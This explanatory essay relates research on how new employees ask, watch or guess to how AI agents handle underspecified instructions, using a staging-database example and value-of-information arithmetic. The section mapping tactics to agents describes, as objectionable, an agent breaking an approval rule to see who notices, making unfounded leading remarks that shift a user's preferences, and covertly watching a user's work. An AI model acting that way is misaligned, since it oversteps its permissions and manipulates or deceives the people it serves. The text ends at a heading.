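# When to ask: what research on new employees' questions says about AI agents that ask or guess

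## The choice between asking, looking, trying and guessing

New employees often lack information that the people around them have, such as what a task includes, which rules matter and who decides. They can ask for it, look it up, try something and watch what happens, or guess. Organizational researchers have studied this choice for decades. Computer scientists now study it in AI agents, which are systems built on a language model that use tools to act over many steps, for example by editing files or running commands.

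Suppose a manager tells an employee in her first week to "clean up the old staging database". A staging database is a copy of a company's data that programmers use to test changes before customers see them. She finds two that fit, one called staging_old and another called staging_2024 that looks abandoned. A programmer could give the same instruction to an AI agent with access to the servers, and the agent could find the same two databases. The instruction is underspecified, which means it leaves out information needed to do what the person wants. It doesn't make clear which database to clean up, or whether "clean up" means deleting the database or only removing stale tables from it.

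The employee and the agent have the same four options. They can ask the person who gave the task a clarifying question. They can look, for instance in the logs that show when a program last connected to each database. They can try something reversible, such as switching one database off without deleting it and waiting for a complaint. Or they can guess from the name and delete staging_old.

An employee asks by walking over to a desk or sending a message, while an agent has more formal channels. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes three in its developer documentation. Claude can end its turn with a question and wait for the next message. It can call a tool named AskUserQuestion, which pauses the work and asks the user up to four multiple-choice questions. It can also attempt an action that no rule has approved in advance, in which case the software stops and shows a permission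 prompt asking the user to approve that particular action before Claude takes it. OpenAI's *Codex* documentation describes a similar mechanism for its coding agent, an "approval policy" that determines when the agent must stop and ask.

A permission prompt is a poor substitute for a clarifying question. It appears because the type of action is restricted, whether or not the agent is unsure, and it shows the user a command without the alternatives. A programmer asked to approve deleting staging_old may well do so and never learn that a second database also fit the description.

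### On record, or in someone's head

Which option makes sense depends on where the missing information is. Anyone with access can look up the date of the last connection to each database, but no log records whether the manager wanted the database deleted or only tidied. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, give the example of a request to book a flight to London that leaves out the budget, the preferred departure time and the traveller's tolerance for layovers. They argue that no gain in model capability can fill such gaps without outside input. That is a little too strong, because past behavior is a partial record of intentions. In their own flight experiment, the agent sees the user's choices in five earlier rounds and can infer some preferences from them.

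Developers have built this distinction into their products. *Improve plan mode prompt (#9968)*, a change to Codex's planning instructions that survives in a public copy of the code, separates "two kinds of unknowns". When the agent can discover a fact, it should search the likely files first and ask only if several candidates remain, if the search finds nothing and a necessary name is missing, or if the ambiguity turns out to be about what the user wants. It should ask about preferences early, offering two to four options and a recommended default. Google's Gemini command-line agent handles facts in the same way. In its planning mode, according to Google's *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI*, the agent checks its assumptions with read-only tools before it changes anything.

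An agent often discovers that a request is ambiguous by searching. In *AppWorld-UL* (2026), a benchmark of agents that must work with both users and tools, a user asks the agent to "return the shirt I bought last week". The agent can look up the purchases, and it has a reason to ask only when it finds several shirts.

Some facts about the world are also known only to people, because nobody wrote them down. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) built planning tasks around such facts in *From Questions to Decisions*. For example, a dispatcher asks for the day's delivery routes but doesn't mention that one driver must be back by 10:00. The records either omit this deadline or give an older time that is now wrong. In the database case, the equivalent would be a finance report that runs against staging_2024 once a year. An agent could search the past month's logs thoroughly and still conclude that nobody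 uses staging_2024.

### The rule, with numbers

Let p be the probability that the best guess is right, L the loss if it is wrong, and c the cost of a question that settles the matter. Guessing costs (1 − p) × L on average and asking costs c every time. So it pays to ask when

(1 − p) × L > c.

In a made-up example, restoring a wrongly deleted database from a backup takes L = 60 minutes, and asking and getting a reply takes c = 3 minutes. Someone who is 80% sure that staging_old is the right database to delete would lose 0.20 × 60 = 12 minutes on average by guessing, so they should ask. At 97%, they would lose only 1.8 minutes on average, so they should guess. The break-even point is p = 1 − c/L = 0.95. If there is no backup and rebuilding the database takes 600 minutes, the threshold rises to 0.995, and someone who is 97% sure should ask.

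If looking at the logs takes half a minute and settles the matter half the time, then looking first and asking only if the logs are inconclusive takes 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.0 minutes on average, compared with 3 for asking at once. Looking can also come before a guess. The table gives the average time in minutes for each course, assuming that an inconclusive look does not change p.

| | p = 0.80, L = 60 | p = 0.97, L = 60 | p = 0.97, L = 600 |
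|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | 12.0 | 1.8 | 18.0 |
| Ask | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Look, then ask if needed | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Look, then guess if needed | 6.5 | 1.4 | 9.5 |

Looking is the best option in every column, but only because it takes so little time here. A search with an even chance of success saves half a question on average, or 1.5 minutes, so asking is better if the search would take longer than that. If a minute of the manager's time counts for more than a minute of searching, a longer search can still be worthwhile.

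Trying something reversible reduces L. If the employee switches staging_old off and leaves its data in place, a wrong choice might take five minutes to undo. At 80% confidence, that averages one minute, less than asking would take, but only if somebody notices the mistake while the data still exist. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes REVOIR, a method by which an assistant asks only if the estimated value of asking, minus the burden of the question, exceeds that of acting. The method also accounts for what the assistant can learn by acting, because the user may correct the result. On ambiguous factual questions, where corrections took little effort, asking often had no estimated benefit over answering at once and letting the user object.

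OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, a guide for developers, gives similar advice. Its suggested instructions let the agent take reversible and read-only steps without asking permission, and have it finish the preparatory work first so that the user approves a concrete result. OpenAI also warns that its GPT-6 Astra model asks more readily than earlier ones, and can therefore stop where the user expected it to make a reasonable assumption and continue.

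The formula adds up minutes regardless of who loses them. A question takes the manager's or user's time and patience, and a new employee who asks may also expect to lose standing or goodwill. The loss from a wrong guess may fall on someone else, such as the colleagues who needed the database. Someone who bears most of c and little of L will ask less often than the rule recommends, even if they estimate p perfectly.

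### Value of information

The left-hand side of the inequality is a simple case of what decision theorists call the value of information, which is the expected improvement in a decision from learning something before making it. Dong and colleagues take the concept from Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961) and Howard (1966) and turn it into a procedure for agents. The agent lists the things the user might mean, assigns each a probability, and calculates the expected value of its best action given those probabilities. For each question it could ask, it then considers the possible answers, each of which would change the probabilities and perhaps the best action. It averages the values of those best actions, weighted by how likely each answer is, to get the value of deciding after the reply. From this it subtracts the value of acting now and a penalty for asking. The agent asks the question with the highest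 net value, and acts once no question has a positive net value.

With two databases and a reply that settles which one is meant, this reduces to the rule above. Acting now is worth −(1 − p) × L and acting after the reply is worth 0, so the difference is (1 − p) × L. The general version also covers partial answers and many possible meanings.

Dong and colleagues compared their method with agents that ask until their stated confidence passes a fixed level. In one guessing game, a correct animal earned 1 point and a correct medical diagnosis earned 10. With a penalty of 0.01 per question, the method scored 14.14, against 11.49 for the best confidence threshold they could find by hand. We would expect this from the arithmetic, since a single confidence level cannot suit both an L of 60 and an L of 600. They used GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both since superseded.

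A question can remove a lot of uncertainty without being useful, because the answer may not change what the agent should do. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who requests a picture of a family at breakfast. An assistant could ask what the family is eating or what wood the table is made of, and if the picture is for a furniture catalog, the table probably matters more. In a starker example from Tang and colleagues, a planner blends ingredients for candy. The true price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but doesn't change the best blend, so the planner loses nothing by not asking about it. The true price of maltose does change the best blend, so it is worth asking about.

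### Horvitz's principles

Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research gave an early statement of the rule for software in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999). The paper proposes twelve principles for programs in which the user and an automated service can each take the initiative, and several concern the choice between asking and guessing. According to these, designers should treat the user's goals as uncertain and have the program weigh the expected benefits and drawbacks before acting. The program should use dialog to resolve the key uncertainties, while taking into account the disruption of bothering the user needlessly. Designers should also limit the harm from poor guesses, and have the program do less, but correctly, when it is unsure.

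His example was LookOut, an add-on to Microsoft's Outlook mail program. It read each message the user opened and estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule something, using a text classifier trained at first on about 1,000 messages. Let B be what the user gains if the program opens the calendar when the user wants it, and C what the user loses if the program opens it unasked when the user doesn't. Acting has a higher expected value than not acting when the probability is above C / (B + C). C is higher when the user is concentrating on other work, so this threshold rises. Adding the option to ask a question creates two thresholds. LookOut did nothing below the lower one, asked between them and acted above the upper one. When it could not work out which day a message referred to, it showed the whole week.

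Horvitz was writing about a program that offers help unprompted, which can usually do nothing without harm. If an agent has been given an instruction, doing nothing leaves the job undone. The part of his analysis that applies most directly to agents is the middle range, where asking is better than either doing nothing or acting.

### Where the rule can mislead

The calculation is only as accurate as p. If the employee feels 97% sure but is right in only 80% of such cases, she expects to lose an average of 1.8 minutes by guessing but actually loses 12, nine more than if she had asked. She needs a well-calibrated p, meaning that about 97% of the things she is 97% sure of are true. Dong and colleagues get their probabilities by prompting the language model to state them, so their method inherits any overconfidence the model has.

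The rule also depends on getting an answer that is correct and settles the matter. Tang and colleagues had 19 participants play the person who holds the missing facts. After a wrong plan, 43% of the participants' replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% of replies from a simulated user, a language model playing the same part. If questions in the database example also failed 43% of the time, with a guess after each failure, asking would stop being worthwhile at about 91% confidence instead of 95%. Sometimes the person does not have the answer yet. The simulated users in *DiscoverLLM* (2026) start out unaware of some of their own wishes, and at first they can say that a draft feels wrong but not why.

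The most awkward requirement is that the asker has to know something is missing. An employee who finds staging_old and stops searching doesn't calculate p, because the instruction never seemed ambiguous to her. Tang and colleagues tested this with pairs of similar-sounding facts, only one of which affected the best plan. For example, the best plan changes if vehicle 1 must return by 10:00, but not if vehicle 2 must return by 10:40. Four frontier models learned 39–52% of the facts that mattered and 32–41% of those that didn't, so their questions were only slightly better aimed than indiscriminate ones. Although they had been told to ask before planning, their first plans were impossible to carry out in 58–98% of tasks, compared with 5–28% when they had every fact from the start. The test is harsher than most offices in one respect, because the person answers only questions about specific objects.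 Asking "any other constraints?" yields no information, whereas a helpful manager would probably mention the one that mattered.

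## How new employees find things out: the seven tactics of Miller and Jablin

A newcomer is someone who has recently entered an organization or role and does not yet know its tasks, rules and people. She can ask openly, drop a hint, ask somebody else, or steer a conversation so the answer comes out without anyone noticing she wanted it. The arithmetic above simplifies this by treating asking as a single act with a single downside. In *Information Seeking During Organizational Entry*, Miller and Jablin (1991) sorted such methods into seven tactics and proposed when newcomers would use them. They presented a theoretical model and a series of propositions, and left the testing to later studies.

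### Why newcomers are uncertain, and why they hesitate to ask

Employers often tell new staff too little, or tell them things they don't need, and some newcomers lack the background to interpret what they hear. In *Newcomer information seeking*, a review of this research, Moring traces much of newcomers' uncertainty to these problems. Changing jobs also makes old habits unreliable, because what was normal at the last company may be wrong at the new one. Miller and Jablin expected newcomers to seek information more deliberately than settled employees do, and to seek less of it as their uncertainty falls. Their model is based on the uncertainty newcomers feel, so it gives no reason to expect a question from someone who hasn't noticed that anything is missing.

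Newcomers hold back from asking because of social cost, the loss of standing or goodwill they expect from it. They may look incompetent or annoy a busy colleague. A question that seems normal in the first week can be embarrassing in the sixth month. Asking can also make a good impression, and Moring cites later work by the management researcher Elizabeth Morrison on newcomers who seem interested and responsible because they ask. But the model concerns what newcomers expect, and they may still expect asking to hurt them.

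Miller and Jablin also thought the choice of tactic would depend on the newcomer's personality and experience, the workplace, the people who could answer, and the kind of information. They distinguished three kinds of information. Referent information is about how to do the job, such as how to shut down a database. Appraisal information is about how well the newcomer is doing it. Relational information is about the newcomer's relations with other people, such as whether the manager trusts the newcomer.

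The tactics with the least social risk tend to give the least reliable information. The manager may miss a hint, and a newcomer who only watches may misread what she sees and never find out. Miller and Jablin therefore expected newcomers who rely on covert tactics to have more role ambiguity, which is doubt about what the job includes, and more role conflict, which arises when different sources give incompatible accounts of it. A newcomer who is afraid to ask stays uncertain for longer, and her questions become more embarrassing as time passes, which can make her even more reluctant to ask.

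### The seven tactics

Harrison (2014) describes all seven tactics in *“What’s It Supposed to Be?” … “Cooked.”*, then looks for five of them among the contestants on *Hell's Kitchen*, a television cooking competition. The employee with the two staging databases could use any of the seven.

A new employee who uses an overt question asks the person who knows, "Which of the two databases did you mean, and do you want me to delete it?" Miller and Jablin expected this from newcomers who feel comfortable with both the person and the subject. Of the seven tactics, it is the quickest way to get a usable answer, but it also shows most clearly what she doesn't know.

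An indirect question is a hint or remark that invites an answer without requesting one. She might tell the manager, "There seem to be two old staging databases." This spares her from admitting that she is confused and him from admitting that his instruction was vague. Newcomers will probably prefer it when a direct question feels awkward. The risk is that he replies "Yes, it's a mess in there" without answering her real question.

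She could instead ask a third party, such as the programmer at the next desk, what the manager usually means by "clean up". Miller and Jablin expected newcomers to do this when the primary source is unavailable, or when they find that person or the subject hard to approach. Newcomers also use third parties to check an answer they already have.

Testing limits means doing something that may be against the rules to learn from the reaction. Suppose the team requires written approval before anyone touches a server, and she switches staging_old off without it to see whether anyone minds. Miller and Jablin called one version of this "Garfinkeling", after the sociologist Harold Garfinkel, in which the newcomer breaks a rule on purpose to learn how much it matters to the people around her. The tactic suits questions about how seriously people take a rule, which she can't learn by reading it. If nobody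 reacts, though, it's hard to tell whether they don't mind or just haven't noticed yet.

Testing limits can also harm someone else. In *How do new employees learn workplace norms and organizational culture?*, Pringle illustrates the tactics with requests for paid time off, which she handled as an office coordinator. Her example of testing limits is deliberately not logging an employee's request. The coordinator would learn how much the rule matters, but the employee might lose a vacation.

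In a disguising conversation, the newcomer hides her question inside small talk. For example, over lunch she complains about the cluttered servers at her last job, hoping that the manager will describe what this team does with old databases, though she can't control what he says. The tactic suits questions that would be embarrassing to ask outright.

Observing means watching how particular people act and copying them. If a colleague is retiring another database this week, the newcomer can see whether he deletes it or only empties it. Miller and Jablin expected newcomers to rely on observing when asking carries a high social risk. But Moring points out that the newcomer needs access to somebody who does the same work, and that she can misunderstand what she sees if she has no chance to talk about it afterwards.

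In surveillance, the newcomer notices what goes on around her, compares it with past experience and works out what it means. Over several weeks, for instance, she might notice that nobody deletes anything, whereas people at her last company did so freely, and conclude that her colleagues consider deletion reckless. She is combining scattered impressions rather than following one person's example, as she would in observing. Miller and Jablin expect newcomers to resort to surveillance when they are very uncertain, and to learn more this way from coworkers than from supervisors, whom they see less often. Surveillance is hard enough to distinguish from observing that Pringle combines the two.

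### Testing the list

Vernon Miller tested the tactics in *An experimental study of newcomers' information seeking behaviors during organizational entry* (1996). He found five distinct ones: overt questions, indirect questions, third parties, observing and testing. The list leaves out disguising conversations, which is close to asking indirect questions, and surveillance, which is close to observing. Newcomers chose different tactics depending on the type of information, its source, the social cost of seeking it and the department they were assigned to. This supports the central claim of the 1991 model, that people adjust how they ask to the social cost they expect.

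In a qualitative dissertation, *An Exploration of the Information Exchange Process*, Sturgis (1997) identified 17 strategies that newcomers use to seek information and 34 by which information reaches them. Earlier frameworks had two, three, five or seven strategies for seeking. Seven is therefore not a definitive count, and the number a researcher finds probably depends a lot on how finely she divides the tactics. The 34 other strategies are a reminder that newcomers also learn a good deal without seeking it, because colleagues tell or show them.

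The clearest evidence on what newcomers ask about comes from accountants. Morrison (1993), in *Newcomer Information-Seeking*, surveyed 205 of them one, three and six months into their jobs. They got technical information mainly by asking and other types mainly by observing. Their sources differed too:

| Type of information | Main method | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| Technical: how to do the work | Asking | Supervisors |
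| Role demands: what the job requires | Observing | Supervisors |
| Performance feedback: how well they are doing | Observing | Supervisors |
| Normative: which behavior and attitudes others expect | Observing | Peers |
| Social: relations with other people | Observing | Peers |

A plausible explanation is that people expect a new accountant to need help with a technical procedure, whereas asking "Am I doing badly?" is uncomfortable for both sides. The pattern was stable over the six months, although growing embarrassment might have led the accountants to ask less. Morrison also found that information seeking was associated with satisfaction, performance and intentions to leave.

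She published another paper on newcomers' information seeking the same year. According to Wanberg and Kammeyer-Mueller's *Predictors and Outcomes of Proactivity in the Socialization Process* (2000), her work on newly recruited accountants also linked seeking information and feedback to social integration.

Researchers have paid less attention to trying things out than to asking and watching. Ostroff and Kozlowski (1992) studied 219 newcomers, who relied more on experimenting than on other people to learn about their tasks. Those who relied more on experimenting or observing also reported more symptoms of stress. Learning by failure may be stressful, or people under stress may avoid asking.

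### How much information seeking is associated with

Two meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, estimate the size of the relationship. *Newcomer adjustment during organizational socialization* (Talya Bauer and colleagues, 2007) pooled 70 samples of newcomers. *New Horizons for Newcomer Organizational Socialization* (Bauer, Erdogan and colleagues, 2024) identified 256 suitable studies and analyzed 183 of them. Both examined social acceptance by colleagues, role clarity (understanding what the job requires) and task mastery (having the skills and confidence to do it). The figures are correlations with information seeking, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

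| | 2007 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Social acceptance | .16 | .25 |
| Role clarity | .17 | .23 |
| Task mastery | .14 | .19 |

If both measures follow a normal distribution, a correlation of .23 means that about 57% of newcomers who seek more information than the median would have above-median role clarity, compared with 43% of those who seek less. That is a real difference, but predictions of a newcomer's role clarity from her information seeking would often be wrong.

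The later correlations are all larger, but Bauer and colleagues present the comparison as descriptive. Because the pool includes so many new studies, the increase doesn't show that seeking information has become more useful.

Several other factors had stronger correlations in the 2024 analysis. Mentoring and support from people already in the organization correlated with the measures of adjustment at .22 to .38. Undermining by them correlated at −.39 to −.50, although these figures come from fewer studies. How colleagues treat a newcomer may therefore matter at least as much as how actively she seeks information. Feedback seeking, which means deliberately trying to find out how well others judge one's work, correlated with the three outcomes in the table at .21 to .32. Culture altered 12 of the 71 relationships that the team could test.

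These averages combine all information seeking into one variable, so they do not show whether newcomers who ask learn more than those who watch. That comparison matters most for Miller and Jablin's model.

### What the surveys leave open

A positive correlation between information seeking and acceptance could mean that asking helps newcomers to be accepted. It fits the reverse equally well, since people who feel accepted probably find it easier to ask, and something else may encourage both. Smith (1993), in *New Employee Adaptation*, found that newcomers sought information more often when their supervisors and coworkers shared more of it. In such an office, a newcomer might ask many questions and learn her job quickly without the questions being the main reason. Personality could have a similar effect, since Wanberg and Kammeyer-Mueller found that extraverted newcomers, and those more open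 to experience, were more proactive.

Surveying people several times helps separate cause from effect only if the possible causes are measured before the outcomes. Wanberg and Kammeyer-Mueller surveyed newcomers in three waves, with personality in the first. But they measured proactive behavior in the second wave, together with social integration, role clarity, job satisfaction and intentions to leave. Only actual departures came later, so for most of the outcomes we can't tell from the timing whether proactive behavior was a cause or an effect.

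Self-reports are another problem, and Smith's thesis shows how serious it can be. She surveyed 253 people who had been in their jobs for about a year or less, and had at least one coworker rate each of them. Several information-seeking strategies were associated with how well the newcomers thought they had mastered the job, but few of these associations remained when she used the coworkers' ratings instead. This may be because people who see themselves as active also see themselves as competent. Coworkers may also be poor judges of what a newcomer has learned, so the result doesn't prove that seeking information is useless. It does suggest caution about any study in which the same person reports both the information seeking and its outcome. In the 2024 meta-analysis, 40% of the studies had data from newcomers and at least one other source.

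Covert tactics are especially hard to study. Harrison left observing and surveillance out of the analysis of *Hell's Kitchen* because a viewer can't tell from a recording whether a contestant looking at another cook's pan is seeking information. A researcher would have to ask the contestant, but people may not remember what they learned by watching, and they have little reason to admit that they broke a rule to see what would happen. Surveys therefore probably undercount surveillance and testing limits, but we don't know by how much.

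Counting questions also doesn't measure whether the answers were worth having. By the value-of-information rule, a newcomer who asks one question that prevents a disastrous deletion has done better than one who asks twenty about things she could have looked up, but a frequency scale would score the second newcomer higher.

The people in these studies were also fairly similar. Wanberg and Kammeyer-Mueller note that the field relies on new graduates in their first jobs and on single occupations such as nursing or accountancy, which makes it hard to distinguish learning a new job from learning to have a job at all. The samples in the 2024 review were more international, but the average newcomer was 28 and most had a university degree.

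### The tactics in an AI agent

The seven tactics also cover most of what an AI agent can do about an incomplete instruction. The table matches each tactic with an agent's nearest equivalent. The matches are based on what each tactic does, and they aren't evidence that agents choose among the options as people do.

| Tactic | Nearest equivalent in an agent | Match | Does it hide what the agent is doing? |
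|---|---|---|---|
| Overt question | Asking the user directly | Close | No |
| Indirect question | Proposing a plan that invites correction | Loose | No, if the plan states what the agent has assumed |
| Third party | Asking another person or another agent | Close for a person, loose for an agent | Only if the user can't find out about it |
| Testing limits | Trying an action and checking the result | Loose | No for an authorized trial; yes, and objectionable, for breaking a rule to see who notices |
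| Disguising conversation | Making a leading remark | Close | Yes, and objectionable |
| Observing | Reading logs and code history | Close | No, if the agent has permission to read them |
| Surveillance | Watching the user's edits | Loose | Yes, and objectionable, if the user doesn't know |

Morrison's accountants asked about technical matters and watched to find out what others expected of them. Developers instruct agents to do almost the opposite. OpenAI, for example, instructs Codex, when planning, to search for facts and ask the user about preferences early. An agent can search thousands of files in the time a new accountant needs to find the right manual, so it has less need to ask technical questions. But it has a harder time learning unwritten preferences, because it usually sees files and messages but not the office.

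A proposed plan resembles an indirect question only loosely, because the plan is open about its purpose. The agent might write: "I plan to delete staging_old and leave staging_2024 alone, because the name suggests that you meant the older one. Correct me if that's wrong." The user can see both the guess and the reason for it. If the agent writes only "I will now clean up the staging database", the user may approve the plan without knowing that the agent made a choice.

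An agent that asks the programmer who last changed a database is like a newcomer who asks the coworker at the next desk. The programmer may know what the database is for but, like the coworker, may not know what the manager wanted. Another agent may well have the answer if it has access to other records. But a second copy of the same model with the same files has no new information about the user's intentions. It can catch an error of reasoning, but its agreement shouldn't count as confirmation.

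A trial action only superficially resembles testing limits. An agent that runs a deletion script on a copy of the database is testing the script, and the test doesn't depend on anyone's reaction. Coding agents also try things on live systems, where a mistake can affect other people. An agent would be Garfinkeling if it switched off staging_old despite the approval rule to learn whether the team enforces it. It would be treating the absence of a complaint as permission. It would also be experimenting on people who had not agreed to take part, and who might mistake the outage for an ordinary fault and spend an afternoon looking for the cause.

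The leading remark is the clearest case of a tactic that is ordinary in people but objectionable in an agent. Suppose the agent writes, "Teams usually delete staging databases after a year", without evidence, to see whether the user agrees. The user doesn't know that the agent is unsure, so he has no reason to think carefully about his reply. He may also believe the remark and change his mind, in which case the agent has altered the preference it was trying to discover. Writing "I don't know whether you want this deleted" would get the same information without either problem.

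Logs and code history are a good substitute for observing colleagues, and in one respect better, because the agent can look at what people did years before it arrived. They share the weakness that Moring describes in human observation. A record might show that a programmer deleted three old databases last spring but not that she regretted deleting one of them. The agent's own observing is easier to study than a newcomer's because the software can record every file the agent opens, though this record doesn't show what the agent concluded from the files.

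Watching the user's edits comes closest to surveillance when the agent draws an inference from several of them. If the user has twice changed "delete" to "archive" in its scripts, the agent might infer that he wants to keep old data. This is useful and unobjectionable if he knows that the agent uses his corrections this way, but it would be objectionable for the agent to follow his work in other files or messages without telling him. The inference could still be wrong, since both edits may have involved customer records that the company must keep by law. If the agent states the inference before acting on it, for example "I'll archive staging_old, as you did with the last two", he can explain how this case differs.

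## What employees weigh before they ask for feedback

Suppose the new employee has found out which staging database the manager meant and has emptied it. She still doesn't know whether he thinks she did it well. Miller and Jablin called this kind of feedback appraisal information.

Susan Ashford and L. L. Cummings pointed out in *Feedback as an individual resource* (1983) that employees seek feedback themselves, whereas much of the older advice had urged supervisors to give more of it. They described feedback as a resource that employees will go to some trouble to get because it helps them reach their goals. An employee can get it through inquiry or monitoring. Inquiry means asking someone directly, for example "Was that the clean-up you wanted?" Monitoring means watching people and events and drawing her own conclusions, for instance from whether the manager gives the next database to her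 or to somebody else. Monitoring includes both observing and surveillance from Miller and Jablin's list.

### The costs and the values

According to Ashford and Cummings, an employee seeks feedback when she expects its value to outweigh the drawbacks of getting it. Asking takes effort, since she has to find the manager and choose a good moment. She also risks losing face, which is the image of herself, for instance as confident and capable, that she wants other people to accept. Asking shows them that she needs feedback, and they may conclude that she is insecure or incompetent. Loss of face is the best-known social risk, but a manager who thinks no less of her may still resent the interruption.

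Feedback can also damage her self-image, an effect researchers call an ego cost. If she read the manager's opinion without his knowing, she wouldn't lose face, but the opinion might still hurt. *A process model of goal orientation and feedback seeking* treats losing face and ego cost as separate costs for that reason.

Monitoring avoids most of the loss of face because nobody needs to know that the employee is curious, but she may misread what she sees. The manager might give the next database to a colleague because he is unhappy with her work, or because the colleague has a free afternoon. Ashford attributes such errors to prior beliefs and cultural cues in *Feedback seeking*, a short summary of her research. An employee who already suspects that she is doing badly will probably take the colleague's assignment as proof.

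Feedback reduces an employee's uncertainty about what people expect and lets her correct mistakes, so it may improve her performance. Asking for it can also raise her standing if her manager takes the request as a sign of ambition, though the same question can lower it. *A self-motives perspective on feedback-seeking behavior* (2007) lists managing other people's impressions among the reasons for asking, along with judging one's own abilities and learning how a new job works.

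### Testing the account

Ashford and Northcraft (1992), in *Conveying More (or Less) Than We Realize*, tested the fear of losing face on 67 psychology students. Each student played a manager at a computer and had 30 minutes to answer ten office memos by choosing responses from a list. After each memo, the student could request a paragraph discussing the possible responses. Some students worked alone in a cubicle. Others sat in a classroom with two observers about ten feet away and a large screen behind them that showed what was on their monitor. Only the student received the printed feedback, so the observers could see that a student had asked but not what the student learned. The experimenters told some of the observed students that the observers were there to find out what kind of person they were. They told the rest that one observer was learning the procedure and the other was there in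 case the computer failed.

The experimenters also varied what they told the students about earlier participants. Some heard that those participants had requested feedback an average of 8.8 times out of ten, some heard 1.2 times, and some heard nothing. The table gives the average number of requests.

| What students heard about others | Alone | Observed | Observed and judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| They asked often | 7.9 | 6.4 | 5.5 |
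| Nothing | 7.6 | 5.2 | 4.0 |
| They seldom asked | 3.8 | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| All students | 6.5 | 4.8 | 3.8 |

Students asked for feedback less when they had an audience, and less still when the audience was judging them. The difference between the audiences might have been larger if every student had believed the instructions, but 46% of those with supposedly harmless observers thought they were being evaluated anyway. Students were more nervous about asking when someone was watching, and this nervousness explained much of the audience's effect. They weren't significantly more anxious about the task as a whole, which makes it less likely that they skipped the feedback just to leave sooner.

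Students asked for feedback much more when they thought that others did, but even those who believed that nearly everyone asked made 2.4 fewer requests in front of judges than alone. With only about seven students in each group, though, the experiment could easily have missed a modest weakening of the judges' effect among students who thought that others asked. Students also had nobody to watch for clues, so the experiment can't show whether people who stop asking start watching others instead.

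Ashford measured both inquiry and monitoring in a 1986 workplace study. The two correlated at .54, so people who asked more also tended to watch more. New employees sought more feedback than those with longer tenure. This fits the 1983 account, since newcomers have more to learn and their colleagues expect them to be uncertain, but the finding doesn't separate those two explanations.

People who ask a lot may differ from people who ask little in shyness or ambition as well as in the costs they perceive, which makes it hard to tell how much those costs matter. Morrison and Vancouver (2000), in *Within-Person Analysis of Information Seeking*, avoided this problem by comparing each person's choices with one another. They studied 282 early-career engineers across several types of information and several sources. The engineers chose what to seek, and from whom, according to the costs and benefits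 they saw in each case. General shyness can't explain why the same engineer goes to one person and not another. The causation could still run partly the other way, because people may come to see someone as approachable after asking that person often.

### Thirty years of studies combined

The largest test of the framework is *How are we doing after 30 years?* (Anseel, Beatty and colleagues, 2015), a meta-analysis of 69 articles. It included only studies of what people did in real or closely simulated workplaces, and excluded studies of intentions because people often intend to seek feedback and then don't. It also left out most research on seeking information, advice or help, which Sherf, Croitoru and McElroy have since analyzed together with feedback seeking in *A reinforcement sensitivity theory view of seeking behaviors at work* (2024). The 2015 results therefore concern questions like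 "How am I doing?" rather than "Which database did you mean?" The second question is probably less embarrassing, at least for a newcomer, so the downsides of asking may matter less there.

The figures are corrected correlations, which estimate how strongly two things would correlate if researchers could measure both without error. The average observed correlation between perceived cost and inquiry was −.21. Dividing it by .90 × .91 to correct for the unreliability of the two questionnaires gives the published −.25, apart from rounding. Anseel and colleagues also report a credibility interval, which describes how much the true correlation varies between settings. If the interval includes zero, the relationship may disappear or reverse in some workplaces. The table gives the number of studies in brackets after each correlation.

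| | All feedback seeking | Inquiry | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived cost | −.17 (10) | −.25 (8) | −.01 (7) |
| Perceived value | .44 (8) | .29 (4) | .37 (4) |
| Time in the organization | −.19 (11) | −.19 (6) | −.21 (4) |
| Uncertainty | −.12 (3) | −.18 (3) | −.09 (3) |
| Role ambiguity | .00 (9) | −.02 (6) | .04 (6) |
| Negative feedback received | .26 (3) | .46 (1) | .11 (1) |
| Job performance | .07 (11) | .13 (4) | −.03 (2) |

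Several of these results are based on very few studies. All the results for uncertainty and negative feedback come from three studies or fewer, and the separate results for value come from four. The results for cost and role ambiguity come from more studies.

### Does watching replace asking?

Employees who see more drawbacks to asking for feedback ask less, but they watch for feedback about as much as anyone else. If both perceived drawbacks and asking follow a normal distribution, about 42% of employees who see above-median drawbacks would ask more than the median employee, compared with 58% of those who see below-median drawbacks. The correlation with asking is fairly consistent, and is stronger than −.15 in roughly nine settings out of ten. For feedback seeking as a whole, the credibility interval includes zero, and Anseel and colleagues list their hypothesis about perceived drawbacks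 as unsupported. Measures that combine asking with watching probably make the effect look weaker.

Employees don't watch for clues more when asking seems riskier or more embarrassing, as they would if watching replaced asking. Those who ask more also watch more, with a corrected correlation of .52 across 31 studies, so most people don't treat the two as alternatives. The data support a weaker claim, that the perceived risk of asking changes the share of feedback that comes from watching. Suppose an employee in a friendly office asks for feedback five times a month and picks up five other clues by watching. In an office where asking is embarrassing, she might ask three times and still pick up five clues. She would have less feedback in total, and a larger share of it would come from watching, which is easier to misread.

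Combining the three correlations gives a slightly stronger hint of a shift. Among employees who ask equally often, those who see greater drawbacks to asking would watch a little more, with a correlation of about .15. This estimate is rough because the three correlations come from partly different sets of studies. One explanation is that an employee who asks despite serious drawbacks probably needs feedback more than a colleague who asks as often but sees only minor ones, so she also watches more.

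Two employees with the same need for feedback may ask at different rates because one is more afraid of looking incompetent, so a manager who hears few questions can't conclude that his staff know how they are doing. Employees who see more value in feedback, by contrast, tend to both ask and monitor more. Someone who does neither may see little use in feedback, but the manager will have trouble identifying her because he can't count how often she watches for cues.

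Evidence on monitoring also helps explain why long-serving employees seek less feedback. They may have less to learn, or they may be embarrassed to ask because colleagues expect them to know their jobs by now. Embarrassment should mainly reduce direct questions, but experienced employees also monitor less, by about the same amount. This suggests that much of the decline comes from having less to learn, although only four studies measured monitoring. However, according to *Beyond the strategies of feedback seeking*, a review chapter, some researchers have found that employees keep asking directly at much the same rate over time, while others have found that they ask less the longer they stay.

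### Do the least certain people ask most?

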